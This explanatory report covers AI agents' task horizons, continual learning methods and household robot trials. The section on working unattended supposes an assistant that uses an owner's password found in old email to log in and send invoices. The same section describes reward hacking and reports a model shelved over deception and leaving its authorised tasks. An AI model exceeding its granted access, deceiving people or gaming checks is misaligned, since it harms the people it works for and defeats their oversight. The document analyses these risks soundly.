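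A software agent has many more means to choose from. An agent that has to find out why the sales ledger disagrees with the bank statement may open any file it has access to, write a small program to compare the two, and try something else if that doesn't work. The user still sets the goal, but a broad instruction leaves more for the agent to decide. If the owners tell it to make the business more profitable, it may have to decide whether to raise prices or drop a difficult client. The agent might treat these choices as means to profit, while the owners might consider them decisions about what kind of business they want.

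Some theorists reserve real agency for systems that set their own ends, as living things do. *A Matter of Time* (2026) points out that a system can do well on a standard benchmark without choosing the tasks or keeping itself alive, and proposes a different score:

VCSA = V̄ · ΔK / (C_data + C_energy + C_dev + C_time)

VCSA stands for viability-corrected skill acquisition. ΔK is the competence the system gains, and the denominator is the total data, energy, development and time it uses. V̄ measures how well the system maintains the conditions for its own existence. It multiplies everything else, so a program that does nothing to maintain itself would score about zero, however capable it is. This may be a reasonable way to compare machines with organisms, but the couple's assistant doesn't need to score well on it. They need it to work unattended and choose its own steps, but they wouldn't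 want it to reconsider whether invoices are worth sending.

### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how difficult a task an agent can finish without help. Its unit is the time a skilled person would need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method, which starts with a collection of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can mark automatically. METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so that times of one hour and four hours average out at two. The agent then attempts each task six times. Finally, METR fits a curve that gives the agent's probability of success on a task that takes people a time t. One way to write it is

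P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, since P is one half when t equals h, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. An agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours and a β of 1 should succeed on 80% of 4-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon is 4 hours.

An agent's "time horizon" measures the difficulty of the tasks it can do by how long they take people, though many people think it means how long the agent can run by itself. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The 50% success rate at the horizon is an average across tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The parts of a long task must also depend on one another, so a thousand separate one-hour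 sums count as only one hour of difficulty.

METR published its latest results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that the most capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. It also reports that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or about tenfold a year. Between 2019 and 2025, it doubled about every seven months.

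The trend is more certain than the figure for any one model. In January, METR (2026) acknowledged that it had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest. By May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and the November update added much longer tasks. In a March analysis, METR (2026) found that fitting other reasonable curves could lower a recent model's 50% horizon by up to 35%, or double its 80% horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked the data to allow for uncertainty about the human times. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

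A tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans doesn't always add the same difficulty for AI, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks with a more flexible curve, and found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth in horizons may have been easier than the chart suggests.

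### From benchmark tasks to real work

An agent with a horizon of a week may not be able to replace an employee for a week. METR's tasks come with complete instructions and a definite test of success. METR also compares the agent with someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, who is slower than a person who knows it well. It has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check.

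OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines work that the company's own researchers delegate to agents. It estimates that agents completed without help 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The mix of tasks changed over those months, so some of the improvement may come from researchers learning what to delegate.

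These results imply a much shorter horizon than a week. If tasks in the two groups typically take 3 hours and 6 hours, fitting METR's type of curve to October's success rates gives a 50% horizon of a little over two hours and an 80% horizon of about 17 minutes. This is a rough calculation from two data points, but other estimates are similar. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) converts the scores of leading models on other benchmarks into METR-style horizons, and gets 26.7 hours at 80% success for September. Naam's central estimates for real work are about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, so the benchmark horizon is 133 times as long as the first and 177 times as long as the second. When he compares the same models on benchmarks and in real work, the ratios fall to 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google.

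Part of the gap may come from the tasks themselves. A researcher can give an agent a vague request or an experiment that could not have worked, in which case the agent's failure reveals little about its ability. METR's tasks mostly exclude such cases because a person has usually completed each task. But people also get vague requests at work, and a good employee asks what they mean. Someone deciding whether to let an agent manage accounts unsupervised should give more weight to its record on ordinary delegated work than to its benchmark horizon.

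The averages also hide large differences between kinds of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, describes the agents as strong at watching tests but weak at writing core code. Models also do better on checkable work than on work that calls for judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In June, METR (2026) saw Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 misread subtle instructions in some difficult tasks and choose poor measures of success in an open-ended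 research project. Its successor, Mythos 5.2, was substantially better than the earlier Fable 5.1 on checkable tasks, but METR (2026) still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

One likely reason is that reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, as it can for much of coding and mathematics. Checking whether a research direction was good may take years. But the split between agents' execution and people's ideas isn't fixed. OpenAI's researchers credited people with the study's sample of ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, and complained about agents' research judgement. They also said that the company's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. One of them had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

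Mathematics is where AI has gone furthest beyond ordinary professional work. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, October 2026). The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts after the discovery of a sign error and revised another fourteen. In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s, which Scott Aaronson discusses in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The theorem concerns the permanent of a matrix, a sum like the determinant but with every minus sign changed to a plus. A computer can find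 a determinant fairly quickly, but the number of additions and multiplications needed for a permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the matrix's size.

These results are strong evidence that a model can choose its own means, since finding a proof is largely a matter of deciding what to try next. They are also evidence of breadth within mathematics and computer science, but weaker evidence of breadth across other kinds of work. GPT-5 already had all 10 points for mathematics on Hendrycks and colleagues' profile in 2025, so a later model could prove VP ≠ VNP without raising its total. The couple need a machine that can also read a smudged receipt and remember whose it was.

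### Working unattended and staying within the task

Agents already do a lot of work that nobody watches closely. More than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers averaged at least four agents running at once at the busiest point of the day, too many for anyone to follow step by step. The Rundown AI also relays Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt, under human supervision. Neither figure shows how much of the work was good or whether the agents did only what people asked.

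An agent can work for hours without help and still go beyond its task. Suppose the assistant can't send the invoices because its access to the accounts has expired. It might find the owner's password in an old email, log in as the owner and send the invoices on time. A test that only checked whether the invoices went out would count this as a success. METR looks for a related problem, reward hacking, in which an agent passes the automatic check without doing the task as intended. Software and human reviewers flag suspicious runs, and METR changes the score where necessary.

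Training a more capable agent doesn't automatically solve this problem. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (September 2026) that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model showed more deception and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. The couple therefore need to know what the assistant does when it can't finish a job with the access they gave it, which a time horizon doesn't measure.

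## Learning on its own

An agent that finishes a week's work by itself may be no better at that work the following week, because the work didn't change its weights. How far a machine learns on its own depends on who picks the experience it learns from, who judges whether it did well, and what persists afterwards. Suppose the couple's assistant posts an invoice to a client's old address. Ideally it would notice the complaint, recognise that it had made a mistake, and check addresses from then on. People do most of the learning if an owner has to find the complaint, mark it as a failure and pay an engineer to retrain the model.

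| Form of learning | Who picks the experience | Who judges success | What persists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Developers, who collect the data | Nobody, since the program compares each prediction with the real text | New weights |
| Reinforcement learning | Developers set the tasks, and the model's own attempts supply the examples | People who compare answers, or an automatic check | New weights |
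| In-context learning | The user, and the agent through its own actions | The model, from whatever feedback reaches its input | Nothing, once the input is gone |
| Written memory | The agent, or a fixed rule about what to note | The agent, or the same rule | Notes outside the model |
| Weight updates after deployment | Depends on the design | Depends on the design | New weights |

Written memory and later weight updates both count as continual learning if the machine improves and keeps its earlier skills. The CLE Team's *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) covers both with one formula,

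(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ stands for the model's weights, s for everything the agent stores outside them, e for the new experience and U for the procedure that learns from it. If the assistant writes "check the address first" in a file, it changes s but not θ.

The CLE Team also grade how much of U the machine controls, using five tiers. On the lowest, fixed rules decide what the agent learns from, when it learns and how it stores the result. On the second, the agent makes those decisions itself within one family of tasks. On the third, it can also make them in unfamiliar fields, and the top two tiers cover research. The team place current systems such as Codex on the first tier, with signs of the second. The second tier would probably be enough for the couple, or the third if they ever change business.

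*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) describes the different drawbacks of notes and weights. People can read, correct or delete a note. A change to the weights takes effect without a lookup and may carry over to cases that no note mentions, but it is hard to find and harder to undo. If a client leaves and asks the couple to erase its records, they can delete a file, but nobody could tell them which weights to change.

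### Catastrophic forgetting

A neural network uses the same weights for many skills, so training on new material can overwrite old ones. Researchers have known about this since 1989, and a network with only two weights is enough to show how it happens. Let its output be

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

and let both weights start at 1. The network has already learned that the input (1, 1) should give 2. Now it has to learn that the input (1, 0) should give 0, but it gives 1. Training changes whichever weights contributed to the error. Only w₁ did, because w₂ was multiplied by 0, so w₁ falls to 0 and the new answer is right. But the old input (1, 1) now gives 1 instead of 2.

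The network could represent both facts with w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 2. Training never reached those values because nothing in the new example depends on w₂. If training had mixed the old example with the new one, it would have reached them.

Mixing in old examples, known as replay, is one of the standard remedies. Regularisation penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. In distillation, the updated network also trains to reproduce the old network's outputs. Other methods add new units for new tasks, or freeze the main network and train a small set of extra weights beside it. Replay is simple but requires keeping the old data, which a bookkeeper's clients may not allow.

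Developers with a lot of new data mostly avoid the problem. According to *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024), developers most often throw the old network away and start again with a fresh one, which they train on everything collected so far. Each retraining of a large language model may cost millions of dollars.

### Loss of plasticity

A network can also lose the ability to learn anything new, whether or not it remembers the old material. Dohare and colleagues call this loss of plasticity, and they tested for it with the ImageNet photograph collection. They gave a network a series of tasks, each of which was to tell apart two of the collection's 1,000 classes, such as cats and houses or stop signs and school buses. For each task, the network went through 1,200 training pictures 250 times and then sorted 200 new ones. The tasks don't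 get harder, so a falling score means the network is learning less well.

The network got up to 88% right on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, it did about as well as, or worse than, a simple linear classifier that started afresh on every pair. Performance declined across a wide range of network designs and training settings, and some popular techniques for improving training made the decline worse.

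In another experiment, a simulated ant learned to walk by reinforcement learning, using PPO, an algorithm that developers also use to train language models on human feedback. When the floor's friction changed every two million steps, the ant walked well until the first change and then worse and worse. Even with constant friction, its performance rose for about three million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps, it failed in every episode.

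In the failing networks, many units had gone dormant, meaning they almost never produced an output. Others had become near copies of one another, and the weights had often grown large. Training starts from small random weights, which give the network a variety of units to build on, but ordinary training gradually reduces that variety.

Continual backpropagation restores the variety a little at a time. Backpropagation is the usual method of calculating how much each weight contributed to an error, so that training can adjust the weight. Continual backpropagation adds a few steps after each adjustment.

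1. Update a running score u of how much each hidden unit contributes to the next layer: u ← 0.99u + 0.01 · |h| · Σ|w|. Here h is the unit's output and the w's are the weights on its outgoing connections.
2. Set aside units that are too new to judge. In one experiment, this meant units less than 1,000 updates old.
3. When a replacement is due, pick the remaining unit with the lowest score.
4. Give that unit new random incoming weights, and set its outgoing weights to zero.

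A unit with output 0.5 and outgoing weights of 0.2, −0.4 and 0.1 contributes 0.5 × (0.2 + 0.4 + 0.1) = 0.35. If its score was 0.10, it rises to 0.1025. The zeros in the last step stop the new unit from disturbing what the network already does. They also give it a score of zero, so without the grace period the algorithm would immediately replace it again. In a layer of 512 units with a replacement rate of 1 in 100,000, the algorithm replaces only about one unit every 200 updates.

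The algorithm kept its plasticity over 5,000 ImageNet tasks, and the ant kept improving. Two older methods that keep weights small also helped, so loss of plasticity isn't inherent in neural networks. But nobody has shown that the algorithm works for large language models, since Dohare and colleagues judged a systematic study of them too expensive.

The algorithm doesn't cure forgetting either. Replacing only the least-used units avoids one source of damage, but the ordinary training step can still overwrite a useful weight, as it did in the network with two weights. Richard Sutton, a co-author of the paper and a founder of modern reinforcement learning, has since called catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind this algorithm, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. The published experiments don't establish that. In one of them, the network learned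 to recognize 100 kinds of object, five new kinds at a time, and kept training on all the earlier kinds so that forgetting wouldn't affect the result.

### Rival programmes

Several research programmes aim at a machine that learns throughout its life, and they disagree most about where its judgement of success should come from. Juyang Weng and colleagues set out an early one in 2001 in *Autonomous Mental Development by Robots and Animals*. Engineers normally study a task and then write a program for it, but Weng and colleagues wanted them to write a developmental program without knowing which tasks the robot would meet. The robot would learn in real time through its sensors and movements, with people as its teachers. This is close to Turing's child machine, except that the robot has a body.

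Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, gave a more detailed design, with six modules, in his position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), which Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) previewed. He started from the fact that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, while self-driving systems need enormous amounts of data. He thought people learn faster because they have a world model, an internal model that predicts what will happen next.

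- The perception module estimates the current state of the world.
- The actor proposes sequences of actions.
- The world model predicts what each sequence would lead to.
- The cost module scores the predictions by how much "discomfort" they involve.
- The short-term memory keeps track of states and their costs.
- The configurator adjusts the other modules to the task at hand.

The actor looks for the sequence of actions with the lowest predicted cost, carries out the first one, and then plans again. If the assistant is about to lift a tall stack of plates, the world model might predict that the top plate will slide off, so the actor would choose to make two trips.

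The cost module has two parts. The first is the intrinsic cost, which covers such things as damage to the machine. Engineers hard-wire it, and the machine can't change it. The second is a trainable critic, which learns to predict future intrinsic costs. The machine can therefore get better at foreseeing the kinds of trouble that engineers defined in advance.

Most of the learning in this design comes from watching, without reward. Two encoders turn a piece of video, x, and the next piece, y, into abstract summaries, and the world model learns to predict the summary of y from the summary of x. This avoids wasting effort on predicting every pixel, including those in the leaves of roadside trees. The encoders could make prediction trivial by producing the same summary for everything, so training also favors summaries that preserve information about the video. In a set of slides, LeCun (2022)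 estimated that this kind of learning gets millions of bits from each sample, whereas reinforcement learning gets a few bits from some samples.

In 2022, it was still undecided how to train the critic and the configurator, as was much of the world model's training. NYU Center for Data Science's *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (2026) describes a world model, developed by Ying Wang with LeCun and others, that adjusts after training. It does this while planning if, for example, an object turns out to be lighter than expected.

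Reward matters much more in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025). David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Sutton argue that imitating people has taken AI a long way but can't take it far beyond what people know. Their example is AlphaProof, which began with about 100,000 proofs by human mathematicians and then generated 100 million more by interacting with a program that checks proofs. They want agents to learn from one long stream of experience, act in the world as well as talk, and plan with world models that the agents continually correct.

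They also want rewards to come from the consequences of an action. Suppose a person reads a recipe and guesses whether the cake will be good. An agent trained on such guesses can't discover a good recipe that the person would have dismissed. If someone bakes the cake and reports how it tasted, the reward comes from the actual result. A health assistant could similarly use resting heart rate and hours of sleep as rewards.

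The agent could pursue the wrong measurement. If the couple's assistant took this month's income as its reward, it might pester clients for early payment until they left. Silver and Sutton propose a second level of learning that uses the user's satisfaction to adjust how the reward combines the measurements. That would help when the couple notice the problem quickly, but they may not find out that a client was unhappy until the client doesn't renew, months later.

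Their forecast has come partly true. Developers now train leading models on automatically checked problems as well as on human text. But the models don't yet learn from a lifelong stream of experience, because developers still generally freeze a model's weights before releasing it.

Some researchers think reinforcement learning needs new foundations for this purpose. In *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Bowling and Elelimy (2025) object, among other things, to its focus on optimal policies and to judging an agent by its expected sum of rewards, J(π) in the earlier formula. A learner that found an optimal policy could stop learning. If the tax rules and the clients keep changing, no fixed policy stays the best.

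Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed founded a company, Oak Lab, in July 2026 to build agents that never stop learning. They argue that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent's picture of it will always be an approximation, which the agent has to keep updating. They call this the big world hypothesis. The company is named after Sutton's Oak architecture, which he summarizes in *The Oak Architecture* (NeurIPS). Every part of an Oak agent learns continually. The agent also builds its own concepts in five steps: it constructs a feature of its experience, sets itself the subtask of bringing that feature about, learns how to do so, learns to predict what will happen if it does, and uses the prediction in planning. An assistant might pick out "the ledger agrees with the bank statement" as a feature, practise making them agree, and later treat doing so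 as a single step in planning the month.

The lab's first published method tackles noise. In ordinary training, the correction to each weight is

wᵢ ← wᵢ + α · δ · xᵢ

where δ is the error, xᵢ is the input on that connection and α is a step size, the same for every weight. Suppose the assistant is learning to predict late payments and a client pays late on a rainy day. The weight for rain gets a share of the correction, although rain has nothing to do with it. Sutton's older algorithm IDBD gives every weight its own step size, αᵢ. If successive corrections to a weight keep pushing the same way, its step size grows, and if they keep cancelling out, as they would for rain, it shrinks. The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack* (2026) reports that the lab's version for neural networks picked out the real pattern in tests where the ordinary method absorbed the noise.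 It learns from each moment once, without storing any data. The long-term aim is an agent with a trillion weights that learns and plans on 20 watts, about what a human brain uses. Those tests are a long way from such an agent.

Sutton's case against present systems is weaker than the case for his own. In June he argued that generative AI imitates well but can't evaluate its own outputs, and so can't make real discoveries, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* (2026). But the AI-written proof that VP ≠ VNP is a real discovery by any ordinary standard. If Sutton replied that leading models no longer learn by imitation alone, his objection wouldn't apply to the models people use.

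The simplest view is that nobody needs to update a model's weights after release. A model can already learn from its input, so a longer context (the amount of input it can take in at once) would let it learn from more experience, and notes could preserve the rest. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* argues that such notes can do the job of continual learning while the model stays fixed, provided that the agent also improves how it chooses, revises and discards them. It argues that longer context alone is not enough, because models use their input less well as it grows and the input is lost when the session ends.

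An assistant that keeps notes can still forget, because its search may keep ranking newer notes above an old one. Its file may contain the owner's request for quiet before nine, but if 400 later notes mention mornings, the request may never reach the model.

### Two tests from 2026

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents improve with experience or were simply good to begin with. Its tasks come from six fields, including sales forecasting, poker and the monitoring of radio signals. Each task is a series of problems that share a hidden pattern the model can't have learned in training. In one, the agent answers 40 questions about a database of product reviews with deliberately obscure labels. Prices are in cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else. The agent may make up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its reward is the share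 of those queries it leaves unused. Halfway through, the database is reorganized, so part of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

Every agent does each problem twice, once with its accumulated experience (stateful) and once without (stateless). Its normalized gain is

ĝ = (r̄_sf − r̄_sl) / (r_max − r̄_sl)

where r̄_sf and r̄_sl are its average rewards with and without experience, and r_max is the highest average reward possible. The gain is therefore the share of the available improvement that the agent achieved.

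In this invented example, r_max is 1. Agent A averages 6 queries a question without experience, which saves 9 of the 15 and gives it a reward of 0.6. With experience it averages 4.5 queries and its reward rises to 0.7, a gain of 0.1/0.4, or 25%. Agent B averages 12 queries without experience and 7.5 with it, so its reward rises from 0.2 to 0.5, a gain of 0.3/0.8, or 37.5%. B learned more, although A still performs better. If outdated beliefs about the database had raised B's average with experience to 13 queries, its gain would have been about −8%.

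The best system, with a gain of 25.4%, was Claude Sonnet 4.6 with plain in-context learning, which just kept the whole history in its input. Asawa and colleagues also tried three dedicated memory systems. The notepad lets the model edit its own notes, Mem0 automatically extracts memories and retrieves the ten most relevant, and ACE updates a playbook after each problem. The table gives the gains in per cent for models they tested both ways.

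| Model | Plain context | Notepad | Mem0 | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4 | 18.2 | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1 | 7.8 | 20.2 | 8.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2 | 9.4 | not tested | not tested |

Plain context did best overall. With GPT-5.4, Mem0 matched its gain but had a lower reward. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the notepad did slightly better than plain context, but by less than the margin of error. ACE cost the most, at $62.80 a run, compared with $18.40 for plain context with the same model. A common failure was an early wrong assumption that persisted despite feedback.

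This somewhat supports the view that context will suffice, but the tasks favour that view. Each task contains tens of problems, so its history is short enough for a model to use. A year of the couple's correspondence would be much longer. The models also date from early 2026 or before.

*Continual Learning Exam* tested newer models on tasks closer to office work. More than 50 experts wrote 120 tasks covering 89 professional roles. Each task has five levels that an agent must pass in order, and later levels draw on findings from earlier ones. In one chip-engineering task, the agent first lists the bug fixes that affect an old processor core, then diagnoses a faulty counter, adapts the fixes, checks their security, and finally writes a notice for customers who own an even older chip. A submission passes only if it meets every item on its checklist, which has about 27 items on average. Levels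 that the agent never reaches count as failures.

The CLE Team ran 17 combinations of model and scaffolding through all 600 levels. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, did best. It passed 42.17% of levels with one submission per level, and 47.67% when it got feedback and a second submission after a failure. In that second run it completed all five levels of 28 tasks. Across the 17 systems, the median gain from feedback and the extra submission was 5.3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 5 gained 13.2 points, while one system got slightly worse. Six models passed an average of 28.2% of levels with one kind of scaffolding and 16.8% with another.

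The 47.67% is easy to misread as a measure of learning. An agent that learned nothing, and had a 76% chance of passing each level it reached, would score about the same, because one failure also loses every level above it:

(0.76 + 0.76² + 0.76³ + 0.76⁴ + 0.76⁵) / 5 ≈ 0.47

The gain from feedback doesn't measure learning alone either, since a second attempt can succeed by luck or by correcting a slip. The CLE Team acknowledge that measuring what agents carry over from one task to the next would require a matched run in which their memory is wiped before each task. Continual Learning Bench includes such a control.

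Both tests kept the models' weights fixed, so they provide no evidence about LeCun's design, Oak Lab's or any other that learns by changing weights. The testers also set the problems and reported whether each answer was good, which left little for the agent to choose or judge. The assistant would often get no such report. A client who switches bookkeepers may never explain why, and the assistant would have to work out for itself which of several hundred emails was the mistake.

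## Robots in unfamiliar homes and workplaces

The couple's assistant also has to clean the kitchen before the client arrives at three. In some ways this is harder than sending the invoices. A robot can't restore a broken mug the way a software agent can usually restore a damaged file, and it will find the mugs in a different place in the next kitchen it cleans.

### The coffee test

In the coffee test, a robot has to enter a house it has never seen and make a cup of coffee. People usually credit the idea to Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple. The robot must find the kitchen, then a coffee machine, coffee, water and a clean mug, some of them behind cupboard doors. It must also work out whether the machine takes pods or ground coffee, hold a packet in one hand while opening it with the other, pour without spilling, and notice if nothing comes out.

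In *BEHAVIOR ROBOT SUITE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues analysed existing robotics benchmarks and concluded that success depends on using both hands together, moving around steadily and precisely, and having a long reach. Making coffee requires all three, plus some knowledge of where people keep things.

Most working robots never face such a test. The robotics company Physical Intelligence explained in 2025 that commercial robots mostly stay in factories and warehouses, where the objects and their locations are known in advance. A robot that generalises weakly can still do well there. The closest to a coffee-making home robot may be Memo, a wheeled machine from Sunday Robotics. The directory humanoid.guide lists espresso among Memo's chores but labels the entry "Not verified". Even if Memo can make espresso in a familiar kitchen, that wouldn't pass the test.

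### How a robot learns a chore

The usual controller for a robot of this kind is a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction into robot movements. Developers typically train such a model in four steps.

1. They start with a vision-language model, which has already learned from pictures and text what a mug looks like and what "beside the sink" means.
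2. People demonstrate chores by teleoperation, which means that they control a robot at a distance. A computer records the camera images, the instruction and every movement.
3. The network learns to imitate the demonstrations.
4. The robot, or a simulated copy of it, practises, and reinforcement learning strengthens whatever works.

In its simplest form, imitation means finding the weights θ that minimise

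L(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖π_θ(oᵢ, ℓᵢ) − aᵢ‖²

Here oᵢ is what the robot's sensors recorded at moment i, ℓᵢ is the instruction, aᵢ is the operator's movement and π_θ(oᵢ, ℓᵢ) is the movement the network outputs. If the operator turned a wrist joint by 10 degrees and the network outputs 7, that joint adds 3² = 9 to the sum.

Demonstrations are slow to collect, because each hour takes at least an hour of somebody's time. The journalist 周 (2026), in *苹果憋了近10年的人形机器人，最后用上了宇树*, puts the market price for demonstrations in China at 500 to 1,000 yuan an hour. The original *Helix*, a model from the Californian company Figure, used about 500 hours of them. Developers therefore look for substitutes, such as recordings of people doing chores with their own hands. Fox (2026) reports in *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots* that more than 90,000 people a week contribute to Figure's collection, Index,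 and that it grows by about 35 minutes of human activity every second, equivalent to about 2,100 people recording around the clock.

Simulation is especially useful for teaching balance because a simulated robot can fall thousands of times without damage. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes how the company trained one balance controller in more than 200,000 simulated environments in parallel. The developers vary the simulated conditions at random so that real conditions fall within the range the controller has trained on.

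Practice also corrects a weakness of imitation. A skilled operator rarely makes mistakes, so the demonstrations contain few examples of how to correct one. If the robot's hand drifts two centimetres from the usual path, the network has little to imitate, and its next movement may take the hand further off. One remedy is to let the robot act while an expert shows what the expert would have done in its place.

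Apple's robot system HALO uses this remedy, as Hu, Abuduweili and colleagues (2026) explain in *Perceptive Humanoid Motion from Simulation*. They first trained a separate simulated expert for each skill and gave it exact information about the shape of its surroundings. They then trained a single network to learn from all the experts using only what a real robot can sense, and sometimes let the network control the simulated robot. Finally, they improved the network with reinforcement learning.

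A trained system usually divides the work between networks that run at different speeds. In the original Helix, a large network interprets the scene seven to nine times a second, and a small one turns its conclusions into movements 200 times a second, as Figure's *Helix* sets out. HALO has three layers:

- A vision-language model looks at the scene every two seconds and picks the next subtask, such as "sit on the chair".
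- A motion generator plans the next five seconds of movement for the whole body, and makes a new plan about three times a second.
- A motion tracker adjusts the joints 50 times a second to follow the plan and keep the robot upright.

The fast layers are necessary because large models respond too slowly. When GPT-6 Astra directly controlled a four-legged robot's walk at 50 commands a second, the robot ran for only five seconds, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026).

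### The trials of 2026

In September, Figure tested its Helix 2.5 model in 30 rented homes in the San Francisco Bay Area. The robot had to tidy a living room, make a bed and fold towels. It succeeded in 237 of 420 trials (56%), according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026).

According to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, to pass, Figure's robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys, or fold the towel completely and place it in the basket. It got no partial credit, and a single safety intervention by a person made the trial a failure. Figure collected no data in the homes and checked that the toys, towels and bedding hadn't appeared in the training data for those chores.

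Figure's chief executive, Adcock (2026), described this as working "without any new training". The robot had no new training for these homes, but Figure had already trained it on all three chores elsewhere. The test therefore shows that a robot can do a familiar chore in an unfamiliar house. The coffee test requires more than this if the robot has never used that kind of machine.

Perhaps the most informative result in the trial is that the same design, with the same training on the chores but no Index pre-training, succeeded only 9% of the time (Fox gives 8%). Only the pre-training differed, so the robot apparently learned a great deal from recordings of people and could use it in new homes. Index also replaced the ready-made vision-language model that earlier versions of Helix started from.

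*HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026), from Caltech and Stanford, connects GPT-6 Astra to a humanoid robot with a library of skills, without using a vision-language-action model. The skills are navigating, picking up, placing, and opening a drawer and taking something out of it. Astra chooses a skill and a target, receives a report of whether the skill worked, and then chooses what to do next. In one test, the robot first explored an unfamiliar kitchen, and Astra used the recordings to build a three-dimensional model of the room. The robot could then fetch medicine from a drawer that was out of its view.

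HomeBody's developers didn't have to train it for that kitchen, and they can replace Astra with a better model when one appears. But HomeBody can only combine the skills in its library. If the coffee machine has a lever and no skill covers pulling levers, HomeBody may be unable to pull it even if Astra's plan is correct. The two published demonstrations, in which HomeBody tidied a kitchen and fetched the medicine, don't show how often the system fails.

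HALO learned its movements entirely in simulation. One program generated 1,000 virtual living rooms, offices and bedrooms, and another generated the robot's movements. Together they produced about 300 hours of training data without teleoperation. Hu and colleagues then tested the robot in six real home environments it had never seen, and it succeeded in 91% of 360 trials.

In simulated tests of sitting on a chair, the success rate rose with the number of rooms used in training, from 43% with one room to 64% with 10, 81% with 100 and 84% with 1,000. The tasks varied much less than the rooms. The training data contain only ten different instructions, five of which tell the robot to walk to something, and a person has to specify the movements for each new task.

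| | Helix 2.5 | HomeBody | HALO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Tidy a living room, make a bed, fold towels | Tidy a kitchen, fetch medicine | Walk to an object, sit, sidestep through a door, crouch, crawl, push a box |
| Unfamiliar places | 30 homes | 1 kitchen | 6 home environments |
| Preparation on site | None | The robot explores, and Astra models the room | None |
| What counts as success | The whole chore, with no safety intervention | Not scored, as these are demonstrations | The skill, without falling or getting stuck |
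| Result | 56% of 420 trials | Two filmed tasks | 91% of 360 trials |

The difference between 91% and 56% does not show that HALO is the better robot. None of its tasks involves picking anything up, and each trial tested a single skill, whereas tidying a living room combines many. A robot with a 96% chance of putting away each toy would clear all 14 only 56% of the time (0.96¹⁴ ≈ 0.56). The developers also tested their own robots and chose the places and tasks.

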